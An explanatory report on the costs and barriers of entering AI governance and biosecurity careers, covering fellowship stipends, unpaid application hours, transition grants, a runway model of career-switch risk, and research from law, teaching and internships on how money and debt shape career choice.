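# Who can afford to enter AI governance and biosecurity: fellowships, unpaid transitions and the make-up of the field

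## What are these careers, and how do people enter them?

AI governance is research and practical work on the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and respond to dangerous biological events, including accidents and deliberate misuse. Biorisk research is the part of biosecurity that studies biological catastrophes and how to prevent them. Neither field has a standard degree or a licensing exam. Many people enter through fellowships, which are fixed-term training, research or placement programmes that select participants by application. Many of them also spend unpaid months before and after the fellowship studying, volunteering and applying for positions.

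The work varies a lot. In AI governance, it includes legal research, technical research for policymakers, lobbying, compliance work and writing internal policies at AI companies, according to Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what AI safety employers look for. AI safety is the wider effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It includes technical research on AI systems as well as governance, and much of the evidence on governance careers comes from surveys of the whole field. People in biosecurity might track new pathogens, write safety rules for laboratories or plan protective equipment for the next pandemic.

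Employers fall into five groups: think tanks (RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), government bodies (the UK's AI Security Institute, the European Commission), universities (Harvard, Stanford), AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) and non-profits such as SecureBio, which works on biosecurity. These examples come from the list of alumni employers on the page for BlueDot's free online course, *Frontier AI Governance*. Job advertisements also use "AI governance" to mean corporate compliance, the rules a bank or a retailer sets for its own use of AI. That is a separate career, and BlueDot warns applicants that its course does not teach it.

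### Four kinds of programme

Part-time courses teach the subject and fit around a job. BlueDot's takes about 40 hours, over six days or six weeks, with readings, exercises and live discussion in a small group. It requires no technical background and includes no research placement. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit with staff in London and Washington, runs a free 12-week course for people who already work on policy in the US government or at think tanks. It takes five hours a week, with live sessions after office hours.

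Research fellows carry out a project under a mentor, usually full-time for about three months. They usually receive a stipend, a fixed payment for living costs that seldom comes with employment benefits. Fellows at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) draft briefings, review bills and organise meetings, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. They see their mentor weekly and present their project in the last week. GovAI's London fellowship also has a track for people who do communications, operations or fundraising. Some fellowships are part-time. The Future Impact Group (FIG) takes on research associates for five to ten hours a week over 12 weeks, according to FIG's *Our Fellowship*.

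In a government placement, a fellow works in a legislature or an agency, normally with pay. Horizon and TechCongress are the best-known American examples. *How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants* (2026) sorts several dozen programmes by difficulty, partly on "vibes" by its author's admission, and places both in the most competitive row. Zurek notes that some public posts also require citizenship, a security clearance or a law or policy degree, none of which can be gained by volunteering.

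Professional network fellowships suit people who want to keep their current job. They offer introductions, training and a title more than an income. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) runs the *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, which takes about five hours a week over five months and pays $5,000. Each fellow writes a policy memo, and staff provide a mentor and help fellows reach experts and officials. About 3,700 people applied for the 2026 cohort, according to FAS's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). FAI's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* is a similar programme for conservatives in American policy, particularly congressional staff and executive branch officials.

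Job titles are a poor guide to seniority or length of appointment. A "Research Fellow" at GovAI is an experienced researcher on a two-year contract, while a "Summer Fellow" is there for three months.

### One route, step by step

Ruth is an invented entrant, a 29-year-old lawyer in Columbus, Ohio. The programmes she passes through are real.

In February she takes BlueDot's course in the evenings. It costs her nothing except 40 hours, and it pays nothing.

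From June to August, Ruth volunteers on the AI Governance Taskforce, run by the non-profit Arcadia Impact, in which small teams write policy papers remotely. *Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce Summer 2026 cohort* describes it as a "selective, unpaid research fellowship". An earlier listing, *AI Governance Taskforce Program (Winter 2026)*, presents it as a way for experienced professionals to move into the field. Ruth works eight hours a week for 12 weeks, a total of 96 hours, on top of her law job. She finishes with a paper to show and a supervisor who can vouch for her.

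In November she applies for GovAI's summer fellowship in Washington and a few other programmes. Applicants are normally unpaid for this step. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant logged 22 hours on a single application to MATS, a large AI safety research programme: four on the general form, 13 on questions from particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test, which is a sample task set for applicants. MATS also required two references, and it did not make an offer. Ruth probably wouldn't have to take the coding test. The same applicant found they could reuse polished answers with little change, so Ruth's later applications should take less time than her first.

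GovAI accepts her, and the following June she leaves the law firm and moves to Washington for three months of full-time research. She is paid for this, as GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* shows for the previous year's cohort, and it is the first money she has received from the field.

Ruth's stipend stops at the end of August, and she begins a second round of applications, mostly for jobs, with another fellowship as the fallback. This round is unpaid apart from the occasional paid work test, and its length is hard to predict. In *New Talent Is Coming to AI Safety* (2026), a set of interviews with people trying to enter the field and people who hire them, one senior professional described a hiring process with eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. Ruth is luckier, as a think tank hires her after four months and she has a salary again in January.

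The transition period is the time between starting to prepare for a job in the field and receiving a steady salary from one. Ruth's lasts 23 months. She still works as a lawyer for most of it, so the expensive part is the last seven months, three on a stipend and four on savings.

Her calendar is an illustration, and many people skip steps or do them in another order. Repeated fellowships may also be less common than people suggest. Chris Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 alumni for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that 12.4% had done an earlier fellowship and 11.1% did another afterwards. Both figures are probably too low. Clay thinks people are much less likely to list the less competitive programmes, which would include most of the unpaid ones.

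### How short fellowships became a common way in

Most of these training programmes are recent. BlueDot Impact, the non-profit behind Ruth's first course, started in 2022 and has trained over 5,000 people in AI and biosecurity. MATS first opened applications to everyone in summer 2022 and accepted 33% of applicants. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who finished every stage of the application, according to figures in the online discussion *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

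Part of the explanation is a shortage of supervisors. Zurek cites interviews with hiring managers by John Teichman of MATS, who concluded that organisations have too few experienced researchers to train beginners and therefore hire people who can already work alone. A fellowship gives beginners a mentor for a few months while they learn to do this, and lets employers who are unwilling to risk a permanent hire see their work first. AI companies also recruit this way. More than 200 people have been through Anthropic's fellows programme since early 2025, and over 35% of past cohorts joined the company full-time.

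The number of fellowship places grew with interest in AI. Pivotal, a research programme in London, went from 15 fellows in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to a commenter on *Should I apply to a 3-5% acceptance rate fellowship?* Tobias H of Pivotal reports that the programme opened a separate biodefence fellowship in 2026. MATS has moved to three rounds a year, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced its first biosecurity track. Zurek observes that a fellowship helps people prove their commitment to employers, and once enough applicants have that proof, those without it look weaker than before.

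### How many people come through

Zurek counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy roles, and her best guess is that their graduates number in the mid-hundreds a year. Both figures come from a review she did in late April 2026, for which she collected every post and document she could find on AI safety hiring from about the past three years and talked to people who work in the field. Nobody keeps a register of programmes, and some offer governance places only in certain years. She had been around AI safety for four months at the time, and she wrote that governance was the part of the review she felt least sure about. The number of graduates is much less certain than the number of programmes, which is fairly easy to check against their websites.

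Zurek estimates that research fellowships across AI safety will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (Topaz, agucova and Bates, 2026) gave the same figure a little earlier. It comes from a projection for 20 named programmes, which used public and private information and extrapolated from actual numbers up to late 2024. Topaz and her co-authors run such programmes and were announcing a new one for generalists, the field's word for people skilled in operations, communications, management or similar work rather than research.

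The total of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows includes only some of those in governance, so subtracting the governance figure from it would not give the number of technical fellows. The 20 programmes it covers include GovAI's and IAPS's, but Horizon and Talos, a European policy fellowship, belong to a separate group of seven non-research programmes with another 300 or so fellows. The total also combines full-time fellowships with unpaid part-time ones, and presumably counts someone who does two programmes in a year twice.

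Even so, the number of graduates looks large for the size of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found 49 organisations doing non-technical AI safety work, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. They had the equivalent of 500 full-time staff and were growing by about 30% a year. That implies roughly 150 new posts a year, compared with several hundred new governance graduates. The comparison is loose, because a count of specialist organisations will miss many posts in ministries, legislatures and companies, and some fellows choose to return to their old jobs. But it suggests that finishing a fellowship doesn't guarantee a paid job, and that a search like Ruth's, which took four months, is an ordinary risk.

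### Money, contacts and affiliation

A lack of money, contacts or affiliation can stop a person during the transition period. Ruth needs enough runway, the length of time she can cover her living costs without earned income, to get from the end of her stipend to her first pay cheque. Contacts are the people who mention an opening before it closes, comment on a draft or write a reference. Affiliation is an applicant's association with a university, a previous fellowship or a community. The most important community here is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. It is a major source of money and people for both fields.

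All three appear in the 2026 interviews, which covered 18 experienced professionals trying to get in and seven people on the hiring side. At least three of the professionals had given up stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and most reported spending hundreds of hours on courses, applications and conferences. Five interviewees with knowledge of hiring described screening questions that tested affiliation fairly directly, by asking which events applicants had attended, which programmes they had done and whether they knew the community's vocabulary. Zurek's own view is that personal connections are the most promising way in for generalists, because research fellowships seldom admit them. The interviewees had mostly come forward after reading an earlier article by the same authors, and they averaged 15 years of work experience. Their accounts are good evidence that the barriers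 exist, but little evidence of how many people each one stops or how well-off the people who got past it were.

The barriers call for different remedies. A grant would cover Ruth's rent in September, but she would still need two referees, whom a well-connected supervisor could find for her. In practice the barriers are hard to separate, because people can often use one advantage to gain another. Ruth gave up her law salary for three months in Washington and gained colleagues she can ask for references. She also gained GovAI's name on her CV, which will help with her next application, including any application for money. So when someone with savings, a famous university and a friend at a think tank gets the job, the outcome alone doesn't show which of these advantages mattered.

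## What does the move into AI governance cost, and who pays?

A fellowship pays for two or three months. Entrants usually cover the other costs themselves, though a few funders give grants towards them: unpaid study and applications, the salary they give up, and rent while they look for a job afterwards. For Ruth, the invented lawyer from Columbus, lost pay is the biggest cost. If her firm paid $90,000 a year, she loses $52,500 in salary over the seven months between leaving it and starting at the think tank. At current rates, her fellowship in Washington would pay $21,000. That leaves her $31,500 short before tax, with no income for four of the seven months.

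### What the fellowships pay

GovAI pays fellows a flat sum for three months in either of its two cities, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* and *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. ERA's *About the Fellowship* sets out the terms of a slightly shorter research programme in Cambridge, England. IAPS lets fellows work remotely after two weeks in Washington, and Pivotal brings its fellows to London for the summer. Horizon and TechCongress place people in government for longer, so their placements are closer to ordinary jobs than to short research stays. The last row of the table covers the unpaid taskforce where Ruth volunteered.

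| Programme | Length | Pay | Housing | Travel | Visa help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, London | 12 weeks from 18 January 2027 | £12,000 | Not listed | Support for getting to London | Sponsors three-month work visas |
| GovAI, Washington | 12 weeks from 18 January 2027 | $21,000 | Not listed | Support for getting to Washington | None; fellows need the right to work in the US |
| IAPS, Washington, London or remote | 12 weeks from 22 February 2027 | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 more in Washington or London | For the opening two weeks only | For the opening two weeks only | Invitation letter for the opening event; no work visas |
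| ERA, Cambridge | 10 weeks from 18 January 2027 | £10,000 | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Pivotal, London | 9 weeks from 29 June 2026 | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows | £2,000 for fellows from outside London | Yes | Not listed |
| Arcadia Impact taskforce, remote | 12 weeks at eight hours a week | Nothing | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

GovAI's London fellows and ERA's fellows get £1,000 a week, and standard Pivotal fellows get £667. In Washington, GovAI and IAPS both pay $1,750 a week, including IAPS's extra $3,000. A weekly £1,000 would be £52,000 over a full year, but nobody gets it for 52 weeks. Ruth's $21,000 over seven months is $3,000 a month before tax. GovAI pays generalists as much as researchers, at least in London, where its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* offered the same £12,000.

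GovAI, IAPS and ERA do not state in their published terms when they pay the stipend. This matters most to people who have to move. A fellow renting a room in London for £1,000 a month, with a deposit of five weeks' rent (the legal maximum for most tenancies in England), would need more than £2,100 for the deposit and first month's rent before moving in. If the programme pays at the end of the month, they would also have to live for four weeks on whatever is left. Someone with £1,500 in the bank may therefore be unable to take the place, even if the stipend would cover the whole stay.

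Stipends have risen quickly. GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26* offered $18,000 for the Washington programme, $3,000 less than the current stipend. A notice on Rutgers University's jobs site listed IAPS's summer 2026 stipend as $15,000, or $22,000 for senior fellows. Pivotal paid £5,000 in summer 2025, according to its *Applications Open*, and £6,000 a year later.

ERA's change is harder to judge. Opportunity Desk (2025), a listings site, described the winter 2026 fellowship as eight weeks at a rate of £34,125 a year, with free accommodation. That is £5,250 in cash, or about £656 a week. The 2027 fellowship pays £344 a week more, but accommodation is no longer on the list of benefits. A fellow is better off if they can find a ten-week let for less than £344 a week and can afford the deposit.

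Some programmes have more money for people who ask. GovAI tells Washington applicants that it may be able to make accommodations if the pay is a barrier, and asks them to email a CV and an explanation. In London, GovAI offers adjustments to senior candidates with "exceptional profiles". IAPS and ERA both give a few fellows extra help with a career transition. None of the programmes publishes an amount for this support, so candidates can't budget for it when deciding whether to apply.

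Part-time fellowships avoid most of the problem because fellows keep their salaries. At about five hours a week, FAS's $5,000 stipend works out to roughly $46 an hour, close to the $44 or so that GovAI's Washington fellowship pays for a 40-hour week.

### Grants for the months in between

A transition grant pays an individual to study, retrain or look for work in the field. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, makes these grants to people in any country and at any career stage, according to its *Career development and transition funding*. The money can cover a degree, an unpaid internship, independent study, a professional certificate or a period of exploring careers. The sample applicants include a management consultant who wants three months to explore options and apply for jobs, and someone who wants to take an unpaid internship at a biosecurity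 think tank. The grants can therefore pay for what stipends leave out, including time spent looking for work.

The short application consists of a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV, transcripts and answers to a few other questions. Coefficient Giving aims to review proposals within six weeks. It is most interested in people who have already engaged deeply with the long-term future or with global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could do serious harm worldwide. Applicants must also explain how the grant would lead to a career in which they could address these problems.

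Coefficient Giving considers financial need only indirectly. It wants its money to make a difference, so it may turn down promising people who have found equivalent funding elsewhere. But the documents it lists include no statement of savings or family income. Recipients must report any other income they receive during the grant, and Coefficient Giving may then change the grant's amount or length. An entrant therefore can't count on keeping a full grant on top of a fellowship stipend.

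Two past recipients show what the grants can pay for. Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, used a grant in 2020 to spend a year on AI governance, six months at each of two research organisations. A second grant supports his doctorate at Cambridge, and he thinks he would otherwise have had to take other work to pay for it. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a biology software company, received three to six months of living costs to study technical AI safety. He then got an internship at SecureBio, dropped his original plan and now works there full-time. He estimates that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant. Coefficient Giving chose these stories and doesn't say alongside them how many people it turned down, so we can't tell from them how often a grant reaches someone who would otherwise have given up.

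BlueDot, which taught Ruth's first course, also runs its own career transition grants. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that BlueDot would help evaluate applications to Coefficient Giving's programme for several weeks, though Coefficient Giving would still make the final decisions. BlueDot may know some applicants well from its courses, but during the joint review people who apply to both organisations might get only one opinion, instead of the two independent ones they would normally hope for.

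### The unpaid hours

Most entrants put time into the move long before they draw on savings. yeedrag, the pseudonymous applicant who spent 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application, logged about 61 hours across seven programmes, counting only once a coding test that two of them shared. Three programmes made offers, which works out to about 20 hours per offer. Two rejected yeedrag, one had not answered, and yeedrag withdrew from the last after accepting a place elsewhere.

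Few people will do as well as yeedrag, who already had a first-author conference paper and had spent an internship on red teaming (attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses). The log leaves out the much longer time it took to build that CV. The programmes were mostly technical, so the coding tests added hours that a governance applicant wouldn't spend.

Rejected applicants also spend time applying. Pivotal puts its own acceptance rate at about 3% and the rate at similar programmes between 1% and 5%. If every applicant spent 22 hours applying, then at a 5% acceptance rate applicants would spend a total of 440 hours for each place, or 11 weeks of full-time work. At 3%, the total would be about 730 hours, or 18 weeks. Real totals are lower, because most applicants are rejected in the first round after filling in a form.

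ERA's first application form takes about two hours, and ERA interviews roughly the top 20% of applicants. The first interview took yeedrag half an hour and the final one an hour, and yeedrag believed that about 3% of applicants reached the final interview and 1% got an offer. On those figures, the average applicant spends just over two hours applying, and all the applicants together spend about 210 hours for every place. The fellowship is 400 hours of work, at 40 hours a week, so applicants do about half a fellowship's worth of unpaid work for each fellow ERA selects. The estimate depends heavily on yeedrag's recollection that 1% got an offer. If ERA took 2%, the total would halve.

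Programmes can reduce the time people spend applying, or pay them for some of it. Pivotal shortened its application after working out that the time it took was a meaningful burden for many people. The main form now takes most applicants under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor they choose. GovAI pays applicants for its work test, which comes in the second round, after a written application and a 20-minute reasoning test.

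Someone with a 3% chance of success per application has a 26% chance of getting at least one offer from ten applications, and with a 5% chance per application this rises to 40%. These figures assume that the outcomes are independent. In practice, programmes look for similar things, so a person rejected by one is more likely than average to be rejected by the next, while someone like yeedrag can get several offers in a season.

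If Ruth spends as long on applications as yeedrag did, she will put in about 200 unpaid hours before the fellowship: 40 on the course, 96 on the taskforce and 61 on forms, tests and interviews. That is five working weeks on top of a law job. Money doesn't solve this for everyone, because a parent of small children may have the savings for a career change but no free evenings to prepare for one.

### A model of the gamble

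People who leave a job to look for one in AI safety are taking a bet, and Dan MacKinlay (2025), in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, works out when it pays. In his model someone stops work, lives on savings for up to a fixed time and applies for suitable jobs as they come up. The search ends when they get one or when the time runs out. Six numbers decide what the attempt is worth:

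- λ is the number of applications they make in a year.
- p is the chance that any one application succeeds.
- S is the yearly gain from the new job over the old one, counting pay, donations and the good they do.
- c is the cost of a year spent searching, including lost pay.
- ρ is the discount rate, which measures how quickly a gain loses value as it moves into the future.
- ℓ is the runway in years.

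The value of the attempt is then

(λpS/ρ − c) × (1 − e^(−(λp + ρ)ℓ)) / (λp + ρ)

The first bracket is the expected gain from a year of searching, minus its cost. Offers arrive at a rate of λp a year, and a gain of S every year from then on is worth S/ρ when the offer comes. The rest of the formula is the expected length of the search, with later months discounted. It is always positive, so the first bracket alone decides whether the attempt is worth making. The break-even chance per application is p = cρ/(λS), which makes the first bracket zero.

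MacKinlay's example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who has six months' savings and gives about a tenth of her income to charity. He estimates cρ/λ, the threshold each of her applications has to meet, at about $690, and the public cost of her time off at $18,000 a year, mainly in lost donations. The $690 is consistent with a search that costs $50,000 a year, two applications a month and a discount rate of one third. Suppose the new job pays $60,000 a year less, ends the $18,000 in donations and does good that Alice values at $100,000. Then S is $22,000, and she breaks even if each application has about a 3.1% chance of success (690/22,000).

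Six months at that rate means about 12 applications and a 31% chance of a job, so an attempt that breaks even by Alice's own values still fails about two times in three. With a 5% chance per application, she would succeed 45% of the time, and the attempt would be worth about $10,000 on average. With a 2% chance, she would succeed 21% of the time and lose about $7,500 on average. Alice has no good way to tell whether her chance is 2% or 5%. MacKinlay treats this as the main problem with the advice she gets, because the organisations that encourage people like her to switch don't supply the success rates she would need.

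Another difficulty with S is that it adds dollars Alice can spend to dollars that stand for the good she does. In this example, her entire gain comes from the second kind, and she takes a $60,000 pay cut. An engineer with a paid-off flat can still make the move, but someone with the same values and talent who needs the $60,000 cannot.

MacKinlay also considers how many applicants would be best for the field. A larger pool helps if a few applicants are far better than the rest, because it is more likely to include one of them. If applicants are much alike, each extra one adds little and will probably fail. Nobody has measured which case is closer to reality. In one scenario with a few exceptional candidates, the field does best with about 11,600 applicants, but more than 178,000 would find it worthwhile to apply.

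MacKinlay explains the difference by comparing Alice's $690 with the $18,000. The comparison is misleading because the $690 is for one application and the $18,000 is for a year. Over a failed six-month attempt, Alice loses about $25,000 and charities lose about $9,000 in donations, so she bears most of the cost. MacKinlay is more convincing when he points out that the organisations that attract applicants bear none of the losses of those who fail, and so have little reason to limit how many they attract.

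He suggests applying for a transition grant as a test, and keeping your job if a major funder turns you down. This is reasonable advice for someone with no other information. But a funder may refuse for other reasons, such as the applicant's existing funding or too little previous involvement with catastrophic risks. And only people with large savings can afford to ignore a refusal.

### What savings change

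The runway, ℓ, doesn't appear in the break-even formula. In MacKinlay's model, a longer runway makes a good bet more valuable and a bad bet more costly, but it never changes whether a bet is worth taking. This is because he treats a dollar as worth the same however many a person has, and leaves out limits on borrowing. So two people with the same talent and costs should make the same choice, even if one has six times the savings.

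Two such people might each spend £2,000 a month while searching, and each would succeed once a year on average if they could search indefinitely. One has £18,000, which lasts nine months and gives a 53% chance of success. The other has £3,000, which lasts about six weeks and gives a 12% chance. The chance is 1 − e^(−t), where t is the number of years the money lasts.

| Situation | Runway | Chance of success before the money runs out |
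|---|---|---|
| £18,000 saved, £2,000 a month | 9 months | 53% |
| £3,000 saved, £2,000 a month | 6 weeks | 12% |
| £18,000 saved, £3,000 a month | 6 months | 39% |
| £3,000 saved, £3,000 a month | 1 month | 8% |
| £3,000 saved, family pays half of the £2,000 | 3 months | 22% |
| £3,000 saved, plus £6,000 left from a stipend | 4½ months | 31% |
| £3,000 saved, plus a £12,000 transition grant | 7½ months | 46% |

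These percentages are calculated from an assumed success rate, and real applicants will differ. The £6,000 is what someone would keep from GovAI's £12,000 if they kept spending £2,000 a month in London for three months and paid no tax, which is optimistic. Comparisons between the rows are more reliable than any single figure. A grant for six months' living costs closes most of the gap between the person with £3,000 and the person with £18,000. A family that pays half the bills helps about half as much as a London stipend, and no application form includes a question about this support.

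Banks seldom lend to someone who has just given up their income and may not get another, so the second person probably can't borrow £15,000 for the job search and repay it from the new salary. Risk also affects the two people differently. Economists often assume that people care about proportional changes in their wealth. On that assumption, spending £1,500 of £3,000 hurts as much as spending £9,000 of £18,000, so the poorer person may be sensible to turn down a bet that is good on average.

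The rows with £3,000 a month stand for people with dependants, high rent or debts. An English graduate's student loan repayments stop when their income does, but payments on a car loan or a credit card continue. In the United States, health insurance usually ends with the job. IAPS gives its fellows access to healthcare benefits during the programme. GovAI's terms for Washington don't mention any, so Ruth should ask before she resigns. She will need cover for the four months afterwards in any case.

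Short runways are probably worse than the table suggests, because hiring takes time. GovAI invites applicants to its work test in August, decides in October and starts paying in January at the earliest. One senior professional in the 2026 interviews went through an eight-month hiring process. Suppose only two months pass between a successful application and the first pay cheque. The person with nine months' savings then has seven months in which to apply, and a 44% chance of success. Someone with six weeks' savings would run out of money before any application made after leaving work could lead to a pay cheque. Even a transition grant would come too late, because Coefficient Giving's target for making a decision is six weeks, which is as long as the savings last.

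### Keeping the job while applying

People with little saved can avoid much of this by applying before they leave their jobs. Suppose the person with £3,000 stays in work and applies at half the pace because they only have evenings free. They expect one success every two years. Their chance of success is 31% after nine months and 53% after 18, and the 53% matches the chance for the person who left work with £18,000. Reaching it takes them twice as long, but they still have their savings.

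The fellowships' calendars let applicants wait for an offer before resigning. GovAI tells applicants its decision in October, three months before the start, and IAPS expects to finish selection by early December for a start in late February. MacKinlay also recommends applying for a few roles first, as a low-effort way to learn about one's chances.

Moving into AI governance still takes resources. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes a late-career move by someone who had spent 20 years at an urban planning firm. The author was still employed, felt no pressure to find something quickly, and had a reduced workload, a supportive family and money for courses, conferences and travel. Someone working full-time with none of these could submit the same applications, but would have less time to prepare them and fewer chances to meet people in the field.

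A full-time fellowship usually means giving up a job. But GovAI may arrange a part-time place in Washington for think-tank researchers, government staff and local professionals whose work already touches on AI governance, and IAPS arranges part-time places for "exceptional candidates". Ruth's law firm might hold her post open for three months. If it won't, she may have to live on her savings when the stipend stops at the end of August.

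An extension is especially valuable at that point. Pivotal funds strong projects for up to six more months, and accepted about 90% of extension applications in its last cohort. More than half of IAPS's last cohort stayed on for four to 12 weeks. ERA offers its top fellows funded positions of six months or more. A fellow with no savings who averages one successful job application a year has a 39% chance of finding a job during a six-month extension, if they can keep applying at the same pace alongside the research.

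## Does lack of money keep people out of comparable careers?

Nobody has run a controlled study of whether savings determine who gets into AI governance or biosecurity. The runway calculation suggests that they do, but it depends on an assumed success rate. Better evidence comes from law, teaching, academia and politics, where people also accept low or no pay early on. In *Liquidity Affects Job Choice*, Coffman, Conlon and colleagues (2019) found that an extra $600 changed the decisions of about one in eight of the neediest would-be teachers in their experiment. It made no measurable difference to those who were less needy.

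A shortage of money can keep people out of a career because nobody will lend to them, or because they hate debt and refuse to borrow. Some people avoid both problems because their parents pay the rent. Others never hear that the career exists, which has more to do with family background than with money. A bridging loan would help people who can't borrow elsewhere, but not people who refuse to borrow or don't know what to apply for.

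### Debt and the first job

Field (2009), in *Educational debt burden and career choice*, used a lottery at New York University's law school to test whether students dislike debt for its own sake. The school promised some admitted students help of equal value if they went into public-interest law, which usually pays much less than a commercial firm. Some had to take out a loan, which the school would repay if they took public-interest jobs. Others had their tuition covered from the start but had to pay it back if they went elsewhere. Under either offer, graduates owed money if they joined a corporate firm and ended up owing nothing if they joined a legal aid charity.

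Field compared two aid offers of equal financial value, with a lottery deciding which one each law student got. Students whose tuition the school had covered were more likely to go into public-interest law. The random assignment makes this good evidence that aversion to debt affects careers. But the experiment covered only one law school, and because both groups were offered help, it doesn't show how many people would have gone into public-interest law without any, or how many never applied because of the cost.

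Rothstein and Rouse (2007), in *Constrained After College*, studied a policy that removed most student debt at an unnamed, wealthy and highly selective American university. In 1998, the university began replacing loans with grants for new students from families earning under about $40,000, and in 2001 it extended the policy to everyone on aid. Students with financial need borrowed $15,485 on average in the classes of 1999 to 2001, and under $3,500 in the classes of 2005 and 2006. Rothstein and Rouse had complete records for 8,641 students, and compared people with similar family finances who had studied under different loan rules. They used students without aid to account for other changes over the period, such as a better job market.

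An extra $10,000 of debt lowered the chance of taking a job in a non-profit, government or education by 5 to 6 percentage points, from a base of about 17%. More than half of this effect came from education, and the remaining two or three points, roughly, came from government and non-profits, the sectors closest to AI governance. The same extra debt raised starting salaries by about $2,000, though this estimate is less certain. It had little effect on the share of students going into high-paying industries such as banking and consulting.

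Standard economic theory predicts that student debt has almost no effect on career choice, because repaying $10,000 over ten years costs about $1,380 a year and a typical graduate's debt is only about 1% of lifetime earnings. Rothstein's explanation for an effect, in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *A focus on schools*, is that someone who already owes $20,000 can't borrow as much for a car or a home, so a higher salary matters more in the first few years.

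Rothstein and Rouse tried to separate the effect of a shortage of cash from aversion to debt by comparing the gifts students promised their university before graduating with what they later gave. Students who hate debt presumably know it before they graduate, and would promise less. Debt seems to have reduced the actual gifts more than the promises, as one would expect if graduates had less cash than they had planned. The difference is small and imprecise, and the researchers call it suggestive.

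The main limitation is that students at this university had unusually lucrative alternatives. More than half of those who had jobs at graduation were going into consulting, banking or finance. The job data also come from a survey in the week before graduation, so they can't show whether the people who chose higher salaries moved into public-interest work later.

In the post *Does Debt Affect Career Choice?*, the Canadian consultancy Higher Education Strategy Associates also questions how far the result applies elsewhere, and reports a contrary one. It asked students to choose between pairs of job features, such as earning potential and fulfilling work, and found little sign that students with loans cared more about earnings. This is weak evidence, because the students were stating preferences before they had to make any repayments. Canada also adjusts some repayments to income, which should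 make debt less of a constraint there.

### A few hundred dollars before the first pay cheque

Teach For America (TFA) is a non-profit that places new teachers in American schools in low-income areas for two years. Someone who graduates in May won't get a teacher's salary until September, and in the meantime has to attend about six weeks of training and perhaps move to another city. TFA offers grants and interest-free loans for this period, and applicants for them must document their bank balances, debts, income and dependants.

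Over three years, Coffman and his co-authors randomly increased these offers for some of the 7,295 applicants in their study. Those applicants didn't know they were getting more than usual.

| Addition to the usual offer | Change in the share joining TFA, neediest tenth | Change, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| $600 loan | 12.2 points higher | None measurable |
| $600 grant | 11.4 points higher | None measurable |
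| $1,200 grant | 17.1 points higher | None measurable |
| $1,800 loan or grant | Not offered | None measurable |

On the usual offer, 61% of the neediest tenth joined TFA, compared with about 74% of everyone else in the first two years. An extra $600 closed almost all of that gap. This is a large effect for a small sum, especially as the neediest applicants were already being offered almost $5,000 on average. The researchers noticed the pattern after two years, ran a third year to check it, and found it again.

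Loans worked as well as grants, even though teachers had to repay them. This suggests that the money helped because it arrived before the first pay cheque, rather than because it raised teachers' pay. In a later survey, people in the neediest tenth who had taken private-sector jobs reported earning about $42,700 a year, slightly less than the $43,300 reported by those who had joined TFA. They may have taken the private-sector jobs because those jobs started sooner.

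Among people on the usual offer who said in the survey that they had needed more money, 88% of the neediest tenth and 88% of everyone else had applied for credit or asked friends and family. But 24% of the neediest had been refused at least once, compared with 14% of the others. Coffman and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem was access to credit rather than aversion to debt. Everyone in the experiment had applied to a scheme that offers loans, however, and people who dislike debt may have stayed away, which weakens the evidence against aversion. The finding also doesn't contradict Field, whose students faced law school tuition rather than an extra $600.

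The neediest tenth of applicants had more cash than the tenth just above them, but also much more credit card and private loan debt. TFA caps its help at the expected cost of moving, so it doesn't cover existing debts. A fellowship that judged need only by savings would miss many of the people for whom a small payment matters most.

### Family help and unadvertised places

Parents can also support people through unpaid or underpaid internships. *Unpaid and underpaid internships* (Holt-White and Cullinane, 2025), a brief for the Sutton Trust, a British social mobility charity, reports that 35% of UK graduates have done such an internship, up from 27% in 2018. About one in five internships is unpaid. According to Legal Cheek's *Legal industry among worst offenders for unpaid internships, study finds* (2025), which covers the same research, 40% of those who did unpaid work experience relied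 on their parents, up from 26% in 2018. Working-class graduates are less likely than middle-class graduates to do any internship, and the gap has grown from 12 to 20 percentage points over the same period.

In BBC News' *Unpaid internship access 'unfair' to working class, students say*, a student in Scotland named Erin describes turning down unpaid opportunities because they would have left her worse off. An older Sutton Trust report, *Over a quarter of graduates have taken on an unpaid internship*, put the cost of an unpaid internship in London at £1,100 a month or more for a single person, and noted that up to 86% of the internships on offer in media and the arts were unpaid. Parents who live in London can save their child much of this cost by providing a bedroom, which is probably a considerable advantage because 80% of London employers offer internships, compared with 59% across the country.

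These surveys can't separate the effect of money from that of other differences between middle-class and working-class graduates, including what they know about getting in. The Sutton Trust says in PoliticsHome that only one internship in ten is open to anyone who wants to apply. People get most of the rest through family and friends or by approaching employers themselves, so a grant for living costs doesn't help someone who never hears of the internship.

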